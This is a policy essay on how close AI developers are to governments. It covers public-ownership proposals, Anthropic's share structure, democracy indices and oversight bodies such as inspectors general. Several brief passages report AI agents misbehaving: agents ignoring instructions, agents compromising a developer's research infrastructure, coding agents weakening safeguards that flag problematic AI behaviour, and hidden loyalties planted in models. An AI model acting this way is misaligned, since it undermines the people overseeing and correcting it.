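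Agents also seem to be worse at open-ended research than at well-defined tasks. In an experiment described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents gave up their most ambitious goals within a day, answered criticism by adding caveats, and ignored explicit instructions. Newer models may do better. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant overall speed-up in AI research, but the next month Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

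In 2026, no chief executive could run a frontier laboratory with AI alone, and a plot to build a hidden loyalty into a model would still need human accomplices or very inattentive colleagues. But employees can lose much of their ability to notice wrongdoing while they still have their jobs. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's nontechnical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. At OpenAI, agents do best at monitoring training runs for problems, a task in which a person might notice something suspicious. Their estimated success rate is 79 percent. Researchers there also ask one another for technical help less often, and one team has stopped holding office hours, so they have fewer chances to learn that a colleague is doing something wrong.

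The number of insiders may start to fall too. Anthropic has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher in a survey would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. These ordinary business preferences can shrink the group of people who could object, even if no one has bad intentions. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

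### Could AI also strengthen the checks?

Developers already train models to refuse some requests, and they could train them to refuse to help with a coup. But whoever trains a model decides what it refuses, and the government can pressure them over that choice. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit accepted Claude's built-in restrictions as evidence that it was a supply chain risk. American soldiers have a duty to disobey plainly illegal orders, but a developer whose model did the same could lose the Pentagon's business.

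Models also disobey when nobody wants them to. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. A ruler who staffed a regime with such systems would take a serious risk, which might deter some plotters. But a model that ignores its developer's instructions may ignore the law too, so unreliable models are a poor substitute for conscientious officials.

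Competition between developers helps with some of the dangers. If the army buys models from several companies, an executive who plants a hidden loyalty in one company's models can't control all of the army's weapons, and engineers can use one company's model to check another's. Competition helps much less when the government is the problem. The Pentagon got Anthropic's rivals to agree to its any-lawful-use term, and an official who wanted AI that put presidential orders first could likewise look for the most willing supplier.

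AI could do the most good by helping overseers who have too few staff. A model cleared for secret work could have given Senator Jay Rockefeller the technical advice he lacked in 2003. It could also have read the six million pages of CIA records that took Senate staff about five years. At 500 tokens a page and $1 per million tokens, reading them would cost about $3,000.

The staff's difficulty went beyond reading, because the CIA controlled which documents they received and made them work on computers at a CIA facility. A committee that used AI there would depend on the agency for access and on a developer for the model, and it might be investigating both. It would also have to make sure that the model did the checking properly. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

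## Would government ownership protect pluralism better than private ownership?

A committee that used AI to check the government would still depend on whoever owns the model. In 2026, people with very different politics argued that the American public should own at least part of the large AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of each one, President Trump spoke favorably of a public share, and Sam Altman suggested a 5 percent share. People use the word "nationalization" for all of these ideas and for a secret government project, though each would give power to different people.

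### Who controls the private developers?

The case for public ownership begins with how few people control the companies. In October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in preparation for selling shares to the public. The filing describes a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and will belong to a holding company run by Anthropic's seven founders. Ordinary investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to a passage quoted in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

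Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, so the seven together hold roughly 10 percent of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. If they do, they will own about 2 percent of Anthropic and still have most of the votes. The special share disappears only if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days.

Anthropic does have an internal check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board and whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank. No voter or public official chose them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate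 governance than for AI safety.

OpenAI's internal check has already failed once. In November 2023 its nonprofit board fired Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he was back and most of the directors were leaving. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where Google's two founders hold about half the votes.

A private developer is in some ways a worse starting point than a government. Americans can replace a president after four years, but Anthropic's other shareholders couldn't outvote its founders even if they all agreed. The Constitution's guarantees of free speech and due process generally bind the government and not private companies. Anyone can request an agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, while OpenAI can ignore such a request. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that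 Amtrak had to respect the First Amendment because the government had created it by statute and had permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. A nationalized AI developer would probably have to respect it too.

If AI also replaced most of a developer's employees, voters, investors and staff might all be unable to check the founders' power. Anyone who thinks this is likely has a good reason to prefer public ownership.

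However, control by a few founders can help a company stand up to the government. If investors had been able to replace Amodei when the dispute with the Pentagon threatened billions of dollars of Anthropic's revenue, they might well have done so and accepted the Pentagon's terms.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case for government control in "The Project," part IV of *Situational Awareness*. He expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, the leading developers "voluntarily" merge, Congress spends trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. The government might not formally own any of this, and could instead work with the developers much as the Pentagon works with Boeing.

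Aschenbrenner mainly forecasts a government project, but he also thinks it would be the best available option. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would at first be the most powerful military weapon, and that democracies put such weapons under elected governments. A chief executive who controlled a superintelligence could overthrow the government, and a private company probably couldn't protect it from China's spies. Courts, laws and military traditions have restrained the American government for more than two centuries, while the special governance structures of AI developers "collapsed the first time they were tested". He adds that the United States doesn't keep its nuclear weapons in check by giving several companies their own arsenals.

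That last point is a good answer to anyone who thinks competition alone can keep a dangerous technology safe. But Aschenbrenner relies partly on generals refusing illegal orders. In a footnote, he warns that a chief executive could stage a coup without employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president in charge of the project might not need the generals for the same reason. Nuclear weapons are also a poor test of how a government would treat its own citizens, since a president can't use them to audit critics or read people's messages.

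Aschenbrenner sees some of the difficulty. He wants Congress to know about the project, suggests that the Senate confirm its senior officials, and hopes allied governments would provide a further check. He also admits that hardly anyone has worked out how these checks would operate. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national project would require, says traditional checks weren't designed for such concentrated power. It proposes mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command to stop any person or group from using superintelligence unchecked. The nuclear chain of command is an odd model for this, because the American system gives the president sole authority to order a launch.

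By December 2026 the government had no such project, though Aschenbrenner's dates haven't passed. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that the forecast depends on picturing AGI as one all-powerful oracle. If AGI is "intelligence on tap", an ingredient in thousands of products, the government can protect military uses of AGI without controlling the whole industry. This view fits events so far fairly well, since the Pentagon has run its own copies of Claude while Anthropic sold the model to law firms. It fits less well when the general model is itself the weapon, as officials feared with Mythos.

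### One project or several?

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether merging the developers would be wise. They first consider whether it would reduce racing. A single project would have no American competitor to beat, so it could spend more time on safety. But teams within it could still race one another, and regulation could slow competing companies without a merger. Competition also gives companies reasons to publish safety research and look for faults in one another's models. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also makes its own models, found the way around Fable 5's safeguards.

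The effect on China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled all its chips, it might gain a longer lead and could use some of that time to be careful. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off America's chip supply. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause.

A single project's effect on information security is uncertain for similar reasons. It would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would also be a more tempting target. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could secure several companies instead, though they say they aren't experts on this.

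They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. It would leave fewer outsiders with the skill to discover misconduct, such as a hidden loyalty in a model. The president could also be much more closely involved with one project than with several. The project could promise to let other companies adapt and sell its models, but officials could break that promise whenever it became inconvenient. Competing companies have a stronger reason to sell their best models, because their income depends on it. This last argument is a little weaker after the events of 2026, since by November OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far stronger than anything they sold.

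The two researchers tentatively conclude that centralization would do more harm than good, mainly because of the risks from concentrated power. They stress that they could easily be wrong, for example if several companies prove impossible to secure or regulation fails to slow them down. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) below 10 percent, lower than many people in the field do. Someone who thought that risk was much higher, and believed a single project would be more careful, could reasonably accept more concentrated power.

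Some people expect the industry to shrink to one developer anyway, because training costs keep rising. Forethought gives a simple reason for doubt. Suppose training a frontier model costs *C*, and the companies that sell such models earn *R* in total. If *n* companies share the revenue equally, each covers its costs as long as:

*R*/*n* ≥ *C*

The market can therefore support about *R*/*C* developers. If revenue is more than twice the cost of training, it can support at least two. This estimate is optimistic because competition usually lowers prices, which reduces *R*, but it does show that high costs alone don't make a monopoly inevitable.

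### Half of every large AI company

Sanders would keep the companies separate but give the public half of each. He argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI developers trained their models on humanity's books, art and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so the public deserves a share of the wealth and a say in how the companies use the technology. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed public wealth funds.

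Sanders introduced a bill on June 18. A summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a one-time tax, paid in stock, on companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue. A seven-member commission would hold and vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. Each company would also have to separate its AI business from its other businesses.

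The companies would pay the tax by issuing new shares. A company with 100 shares would create another 100 for the government, according to *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank. The tax would apply to every class of share, so the Anthropic founders' 50.1 percent of the vote would probably fall to about 25 percent. The government would have exactly half, enough to block a decision but not to win a vote alone. This supports the bill on pluralist grounds, because neither the founders nor the state could run the company without some support from others.

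But the same commission would have this power at every large developer. American Action Forum points out that competition law generally forbids one person from serving as a director of two competing companies. Under the bill, the government's directors at every large developer would pursue the same official goals, even against a company's financial interests, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic in February 2026, the company's leaders answered to nobody in Washington, but under Sanders's plan, people nominated by the president would hold half of its votes. The limit on party membership would help only if commissioners could keep their jobs after angering the president, and the Democrats on the surveillance oversight board lost theirs.

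Voters would also have a conflict of interest. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year could give everyone in America more than $1,000. That would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. A politician who wanted to restrict the companies might then have to explain why the checks were getting smaller. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, roughly halved the dividend that the state pays residents from its oil fund. Two years later Mike Dunleavy was elected governor after promising to restore the dividend.

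The bill had no cosponsors in June, according to Fortune (2026). The new Democratic majorities may be friendlier to it, but Trump could veto it.

### A smaller stake

On June 5, Trump told reporters that the American public could become "a partner with the companies" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He thought people would like AI better if they shared in its success. Altman had reportedly suggested giving the government shares as early as 2025. In July, Altman floated the idea of each leading company giving 5 percent of its equity to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

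David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed both plans and blamed the developers for inviting them. He argued that Altman and Amodei had told people AI would destroy huge numbers of jobs and had done too little to explain its benefits. Sacks said he could "almost support" Sanders's plan as a "stupidity tax". He has a point, since Trump presented the public share partly as a way to make AI more popular. But Sanders's argument about who created the training data would still apply even if the executives had said nothing about jobs. The warnings might also be correct, which would weaken the case for calling them stupid.

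Sacks's more important objection is that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that has already begun. He fears that a government-owned AI could rewrite history, watch Americans and enforce political conformity. That danger is much greater with a controlling stake than with 5 percent. Adam Thierer, writing for R Street, a free-market think tank, thinks even a small stake would let politicians influence a company. He cites the Trump administration's use of its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer worries that officials would use similar influence to control what a model tells people, and that companies would work harder to please officials than customers. The U.S. Steel case is good evidence, but that share came with special powers, and the government could hold shares without them.

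*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes how government ownership might work. A separate public fund would own the shares, so no department that regulates or buys AI would control them. The fund would have few or no votes and no power over what models say. The companies would get no bailouts, no protection from lawsuits or antitrust cases, and no advantage in winning contracts.

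These rules would reduce the government's influence over the companies more than the companies' influence over the government. Kalash himself notes that a company might regard a stake of 1, 2 or 5 percent as political insurance. If a 50 percent stake in the companies covered by Bernie Sanders's bill is worth $7 trillion, a 5 percent stake is worth about $700 billion, and any Treasury secretary would notice if a new safety rule cut its value. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier make the same objection to public shareholding in general. They cite Norway, where they think the state's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy. They would rather tax AI companies and spend public money on a separate public model.

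### Running AI as a public service

By August, Schneier and Nathan Sanders had gone further, proposing in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them. Research would continue in something like a national laboratory. Cities and regions could own the data centers, as many already own their electricity or water supply. The models would be open to inspection and free of advertising, and Congress would supervise the work.

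This removes the conflict in their June article, because an agency with no shareholders doesn't need a high share price. But the plan depends on a market collapse that hadn't happened. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and $131 billion on hand. The term "national laboratory" is also ambiguous. Some national laboratories study particle physics and publish their findings, while Los Alamos and Livermore design nuclear weapons.

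The United States already has a large federal utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which Congress created in 1933 to build dams and sell electricity. The president nominates its directors and the Senate confirms them. In 2020 Trump dismissed two of them, including the chairman, over a plan to outsource technology jobs, and the TVA dropped the plan. In 2025 he dismissed more, and for months the board had too few members to do normal business. Civilian ownership also doesn't guarantee civilian use. During the Second World War the TVA powered the secret uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and hardly anyone in the valley knew what the electricity was for.

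In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and wants the government to take the companies without paying for them. He sees ownership of AI as a question of whether the people or the companies are sovereign, and thinks the government could use the Defense Production Act to take control. The act isn't well suited to this, because Congress let its power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The steel seizure ruling would make it hard for a president to act without a new law, and the Constitution would require compensation even with one. Ackerman is also alarmed that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state. Confiscation would give their models to the government that runs it, so the public would gain nothing until there were strong new limits on the security agencies.

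### Four designs compared

These proposals fit into four basic designs, although Sanders's bill falls between a public utility and an equity stake:

| | Secret military project | Civilian public utility | Passive equity stake | Regulated private competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse an order? | Individual staff, who could lose their clearances | The agency's board, if the president can't dismiss it | The company | Each company separately |
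| Who can see inside? | A few officials and members of Congress | Congress, auditors and the public, except for classified work | Investors and regulators, except for classified work | Regulators and outside evaluators, except for classified work |
| Who appoints the leaders? | The president, perhaps with the Senate | The president and Senate, or local authorities | Founders and other shareholders | Founders and other shareholders |
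| What survives a change of government? | The models, now under the new president | The agency, until Congress changes the law | The shares, though a new government could use them differently | The companies and their founders' control |

A secret military project is the worst of the four for pluralism. Voters could replace the president in charge, which they can't do with Anthropic's founders. But the new president would inherit all the power, and a sitting president could use it to avoid losing an election. The staff would have nowhere else to do the same work, so refusing an order would probably end their careers in the field.

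A civilian utility would be much more open, and local ownership could spread control further. How well it worked would depend on whether its leaders could keep their jobs after refusing a president, and the TVA's history is discouraging. A small passive government stake would barely change who can refuse an order, and it would slightly weaken the government's willingness to regulate.

Regulated private competition best protects a developer's ability to refuse government demands, because the president can't dismiss a company's chief executive and each company decides for itself. Congress already has a draft covering part of this design. Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes safety frameworks, critical incident reports and independent organizations that verify developers' work. But companies' formal independence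 isn't enough. The Pentagon found other suppliers when Anthropic refused its terms, and The Cairo Review argues that company and state governance are already converging as the riskiest models come under monitoring and controlled access. Regulated competition also leaves the founders in charge, and none of the four designs would let the public see classified work.

A public model could make up for some of this if the government built it alongside the private ones. Sanders and Schneier point to Apertus, a Swiss model that public institutions developed using public computers and properly licensed data. A model like this would add a center of power without merging the existing ones, and hospitals or courts could use it if they didn't trust a private developer. But Apertus isn't close to the frontier. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic alone has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing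 power over several years. The federal research budget is about $200 billion a year. A public model that could compete with Claude would therefore need an enormous appropriation, which Congress would have to debate.

The case for private ownership also weakens if competition disappears. Forethought suggests making the leading developer sell cheap access to models close to its best. The developer could also be required to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the computing power of its best one, so that they never fall too far behind. If one company pulled far ahead anyway, its founders would have the kind of power Aschenbrenner fears, and a civilian agency with a protected board would probably be a safer owner.

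## Are checks weakening across democracies, and is AI a cause?

Somebody outside the AI developers and the government has to be able to restrain both, whoever owns the developers. Several organizations score legislatures, courts and the press around the world every year. All of them lowered the United States' score in their 2026 editions, though by very different amounts and mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI.

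### What the 2026 editions found

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, rates countries from 0 to 1 on its Liberal Democracy Index, which combines the quality of elections with the limits on the executive. The United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. According to V-Dem, only 36 of the 25,464 yearly country scores since 1789 show a bigger one-year drop.

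Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) report in *Democracy Report 2026* that Congress weakened the most. Its score for constraining the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61, the lowest in over a century. The courts' score fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84. The score for freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025.

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) lowered the United States' score by only three points, from 84 to 81 out of 100. It took off one point for gridlock in Congress and the president's claims of unilateral power, one for weaker safeguards against corruption, and one for reprisals against political speech. The country's scores for the media and the judiciary stayed at 3 out of 4. Reporters Without Borders' *2026 RSF Index* (2026), which ranks press freedom, moved the United States down seven places to 64th of 180.

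Pew Research Center has put the V-Dem and Freedom House scores beside those of the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), which uses a ten-point scale:

| United States | 2010 | 2016 | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 94 | 89 | 83 | 83 | 84 | 81 |
| EIU (0 to 10) | 8.18 | 7.98 | 7.92 | 7.85 | 7.85 | 7.65 |

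Other democracies with AI ambitions vary a lot. Nord and colleagues give France 0.80, Britain 0.69 and Israel 0.59. They added Britain to their list of countries becoming less democratic, mainly because freedom of expression and the media had fallen to its lowest level in decades. But Britain still scores 0.90 for civil liberties and limits on the executive, against 0.75 for the United States. Reporters Without Borders ranks France 25th for press freedom and Israel 116th, down four places from the year before.

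### How much the scores can tell us

V-Dem typically has five or more experts rate each indicator, then combines their ratings statistically and publishes a margin of error. For the United States in 2025, the range was 0.51 to 0.62, so even the high estimate is far below the previous year's score. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026) explains that outside analysts propose its ratings, advisers vet them and the staff agree on a final version. Each question gets a whole number from 0 to 4, so a court or legislature can weaken quite a bit before the country loses a point. This probably explains some of the gap between the two indices.

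Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index combines a count of abuses with a questionnaire for specialists. Comparisons of its rankings over long periods need care. Radio Free's *Global Press Freedom Hits Record Low* (2026) notes that the United States ranked 17th in 2002. However, that first ranking covered only 139 countries, and Reporters Without Borders changed its method in 2022.

Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators wrote a commentary, printed in V-Dem's own report, that calls some of the report's conclusions "overstated and lacking in nuance". They point out that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change on the Liberal Democracy Index in 2025. But they don't dispute the American decline, which they call the year's big story.

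The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised a more basic objection in 2024. They argued that experts exposed to gloomy news may score countries lower because they expect decline. Using countable measures such as how often incumbents lose elections, they found little sign of a global decline. The usual reply is that modern leaders keep holding elections while weakening other checks on their power, so election results miss the damage. Both arguments have merit. All the indices show a decline in the United States in 2025, and I trust that direction much more than the size they report.

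### Would it have happened without AI?

The decline started too early for AI partnerships to have caused it. V-Dem's American score had dropped to 0.73 by 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and Freedom House's had been falling since the early 2010s. Reporters Without Borders says American press freedom had been declining for a decade, according to GIJN (2026). By the time the Pentagon awarded large contracts to four frontier developers in July 2025, the president had already fired inspectors general, frozen money Congress had approved and punished law firms that opposed him.

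Three other countries also show no clear link between AI development and weakening checks. Hungary's score on V-Dem's index has fallen by 0.45 since 2009 and Serbia's by 0.31, though neither country has a frontier AI developer. South Korea is spending heavily on AI, and its score rose in 2025 after its parliament defeated the president's attempt to impose martial law.

AI is involved in parts of the American case. Freedom House reports that Elon Musk spent more than $280 million on the 2024 election and then ran a government office that tried to seize control of agencies' databases. Musk also owned xAI, so the head of a frontier AI developer was working inside the government. But he gained that position through his money and his social media platform, and he would probably have had the same influence without an AI company.

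The stronger example is the point Freedom House deducted for reprisals against speech, partly because the government had searched foreigners' social media posts and revoked visas over what it found. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was using AI for some of this. Officials chose the policy, but AI may have let them apply it to far more people.

Weak checks also sometimes seem to influence AI policy. In May 2025 an investment firm controlled by the United Arab Emirates agreed to use a cryptocurrency from a company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy for a $2 billion deal. Weeks later the administration scrapped a limit on advanced chip exports and gave the Emirates access to the chips. Freedom House doesn't show that the access was given in exchange for the deal, but stronger ethics rules would have kept that question from arising.

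Backsliding has therefore probably helped fusion more than fusion has caused backsliding. A Congress that has stopped investigating the president is unlikely to ask what the NSA does with Mythos. The indices can't confirm this, because V-Dem's and Freedom House's 2026 editions stop at the end of 2025, before the Pentagon punished Anthropic and the White House wrote its secret testing framework, and because none of the indices measures how closely a government is tied to its AI developers.

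A researcher could compare agencies within one government. Let *A* be some measure of openness at agencies with close AI partnerships, and *B* the same measure at agencies without them, each taken before (1) and after (2) the partnerships began. The effect of the partnerships is then roughly:

(*A*₂ − *A*₁) − (*B*₂ − *B*₁)

Suppose the share of information requests answered on time fell from 60 percent to 40 percent in the first group and from 60 to 45 in the second. The partnerships would account for about 5 points of the first group's 20-point fall, and the other 15 would have happened anyway. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the partnerships. That is doubtful, because spy agencies were among the first to adopt AI and were already secretive.

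Documents are better evidence where they exist. Judge Lin could tie the government's treatment of Anthropic to the company's public statements because she had the Pentagon's memo.

The most worrying effect of AI would show up later, if democracies failed to recover from decline. Nord and colleagues report that roughly 70 percent of recent episodes of democratic decline have eventually reversed, most often around the end of the first electoral cycle. If AI helps governments entrench themselves, that share should fall among the countries that use it most, though it would take many years to find out.

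### Britain's secret order to Apple

In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted iCloud data, reportedly including data that belonged to people outside Britain. It issued the order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which forbids a company to reveal that it has received one. The Washington Post reported the order on February 7. Two weeks later Apple stopped offering British customers its strongest encryption for backups and photos. Apple could not explain why, but people could infer the reason from the Post's report.

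Apple also challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the case's existence secret. News organizations, civil-liberties groups and members of the US Congress objected, and on April 7 the tribunal ruled that the public could know that Apple was suing and whom it was suing. The judges would not say whether the press reports were accurate. Both sides later agreed to argue the case on "assumed facts", so that lawyers could debate the law in public without the government confirming the order. American judges could use the same method for a secret AI program.

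In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order that covered only British users.

The company, the press and the court all acted independently of the government here, which is encouraging. But the tribunal had to decide whether to acknowledge the case only because a leak had revealed the order. The most effective pressure seems to have come from Washington, and it protected Americans. British users lost their strongest encryption and reportedly became the only targets of the new order.

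### Britain's agreements with AI developers

Britain has dealt with AI developers much more openly. It signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 on using Claude in public services, another with OpenAI that July, and a partnership with Google DeepMind in December. The government published the OpenAI memorandum, which is not legally binding and mentions possible uses in justice, defense and security.

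Because Britain has agreements with several companies, it can turn to another if one disappoints. The companies also earn most of their money elsewhere and could afford to refuse a British request. The greater risk is that ministers become reluctant to regulate firms whose investment they are courting. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill. The agreements may have contributed to the delay, but so may the Trump administration's hostility to foreign regulation of American technology companies.

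### The exemption in Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most ambitious AI law passed by any group of democracies, but it does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member country, which gave legislators a legal reason for an exemption, and France and others wanted a broad one.

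The AI Act's national security exemption is broader than it had to be. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that a government could not escape European privacy law merely by citing national security when it made telephone companies hand over customers' data, because the companies were doing the work and EU law covered them. The AI Act rules out a similar argument by applying its exemption "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so a private contractor that runs a watch-list system solely for a spy agency is exempt too.

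If police use the same system for ordinary crime, the act applies to that use. National courts and the European Court of Human Rights can still hear complaints. In 2021 the human rights court ruled that Britain's mass interception of communications had violated privacy and press freedom, in a case that began after Edward Snowden's leaks. So European courts remain independent enough to rule against an intelligence agency, but they depend on leaks as much as American courts do. EU lawmakers could have used the AI Act to require disclosure of some of the facts to a regulator, without a leak, but chose not to.

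### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. They relied on leaked company documents and on sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. In May, Microsoft had said that a review found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

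This time the company hired outside lawyers and investigated again. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told staff that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Smith said Microsoft had not read its customer's files, and he credited the Guardian with information the company could not have obtained from its own records.

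A company can therefore stop serving a military surveillance program during a war if reporters tell it what is going on. But Microsoft was in an unusually strong position. It is far richer than the customer it refused, and its employees had been protesting for months. Israel also could not bar it from the American market, whereas Anthropic had to refuse its own government.

The effect on the surveillance was probably small. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of Microsoft's data center within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Under a 2021 contract, Amazon and Google had reportedly agreed not to restrict how the Israeli government used their services. OpenAI and xAI later accepted a similar Pentagon term allowing any lawful use. Israel's courts had no visible role.

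### Can allies check Washington?

Foreign courts have changed American surveillance rules before. In 2015 and again in 2020, the EU's highest court struck down agreements that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States, because American law gave Europeans too little protection from the NSA. American companies badly needed the data. In October 2022 President Biden limited some surveillance and created a body to hear Europeans' complaints.

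That check has since weakened. The new data agreement relied partly on the surveillance oversight board, which lost its quorum in January 2025. A lower EU court still upheld the agreement that September, because it judged the facts as they stood in 2023.

Allies also have things that Washington wants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Refusing to supply those machines would be an enormous step and would also hurt the Netherlands. Allies can withhold intelligence more easily. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing some information about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought American strikes on them were illegal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio disputed the report, and the strikes continued.

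AI makes the allies' position worse if they depend on American models. The June 12 export order showed that the Commerce Department could cut off their hospitals and banks from those models with one letter. A government at risk of this will hesitate to criticize how the Pentagon uses the same model. Developing models at home would help. France's military has an agreement with the Paris developer Mistral, but Mistral's models are not as capable as the best American ones.

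Britain may have the most practical way to help. Its AI Security Institute has tested American models before release and published some of the results, so it could still tell Americans what the models can do if the US government keeps its own test results secret. But the institute needs the companies' permission, and they may not give it if the White House objects.

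## Which safeguards could keep close partnerships accountable?

Britain's institute can test American models only while the companies let it. Safeguards inside the United States often have the same weakness, because someone who would prefer less scrutiny can remove them. For example, a president can dismiss a watchdog, and a developer can retrain a model. Past scandals can help show which safeguards would hold up.

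### Inspectors general

Congress created inspectors general in 1978 to investigate waste and abuse from inside federal agencies. They can read classified files, and they report to Congress as well as to the head of the agency. One of their investigations concerned a very close partnership between the FBI and phone companies. Between 2003 and 2006, the FBI got phone records by sending companies more than 700 letters that claimed an emergency, often when there was none. Employees of three phone companies worked inside an FBI office, where agents sometimes requested records on sticky notes. The Justice Department's inspector general exposed this in 2007 and 2010, and the FBI banned the letters.

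Inspectors general are less effective when senior officials want to keep them out. The NSA's own inspector general had to wait ten months for access to Bush's surveillance program. By law, the defense secretary can stop an inspector general's investigation if it involves intelligence or operational plans, although the inspector general must then tell Congress. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before dismissing an inspector general. Trump ignored that rule when he dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. That September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law, but she didn't reinstate the inspectors general who had sued, because he could give notice and dismiss them again.

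Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends better equipping the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, to examine AI in national security. The president can't dismiss the head of the GAO, who serves a 15-year term. Auditors with clearances would pose little security risk, but they would still need the agencies to share their files.

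### The privacy board and the surveillance court's advocates

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board gave the public its best account of the phone-records program, but only after Edward Snowden had exposed it. The board had no members from early 2008 until August 2012, because presidents were slow to nominate people and the Senate was slow to confirm them. Its three Democrats were dismissed in January 2025. A judge ruled the dismissals illegal that May, but an appeals court let them stand while the case continued. The law that created the board doesn't explicitly protect its members from dismissal. It also limits the board to counterterrorism, so an AI system that looked for tax cheats or illegal immigrants might be outside its remit even if every seat were full.

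Before 2015 the surveillance court usually heard only from the government. The USA FREEDOM Act required the court to pick a panel of outside lawyers with security clearances and to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds an appointment inappropriate. These lawyers have won some arguments. In 2018 the court agreed with three of them that the FBI had to keep separate records of its searches for information about Americans, and an appeals court upheld this the next year. The number of these searches later fell, which would be hard to know without such records.

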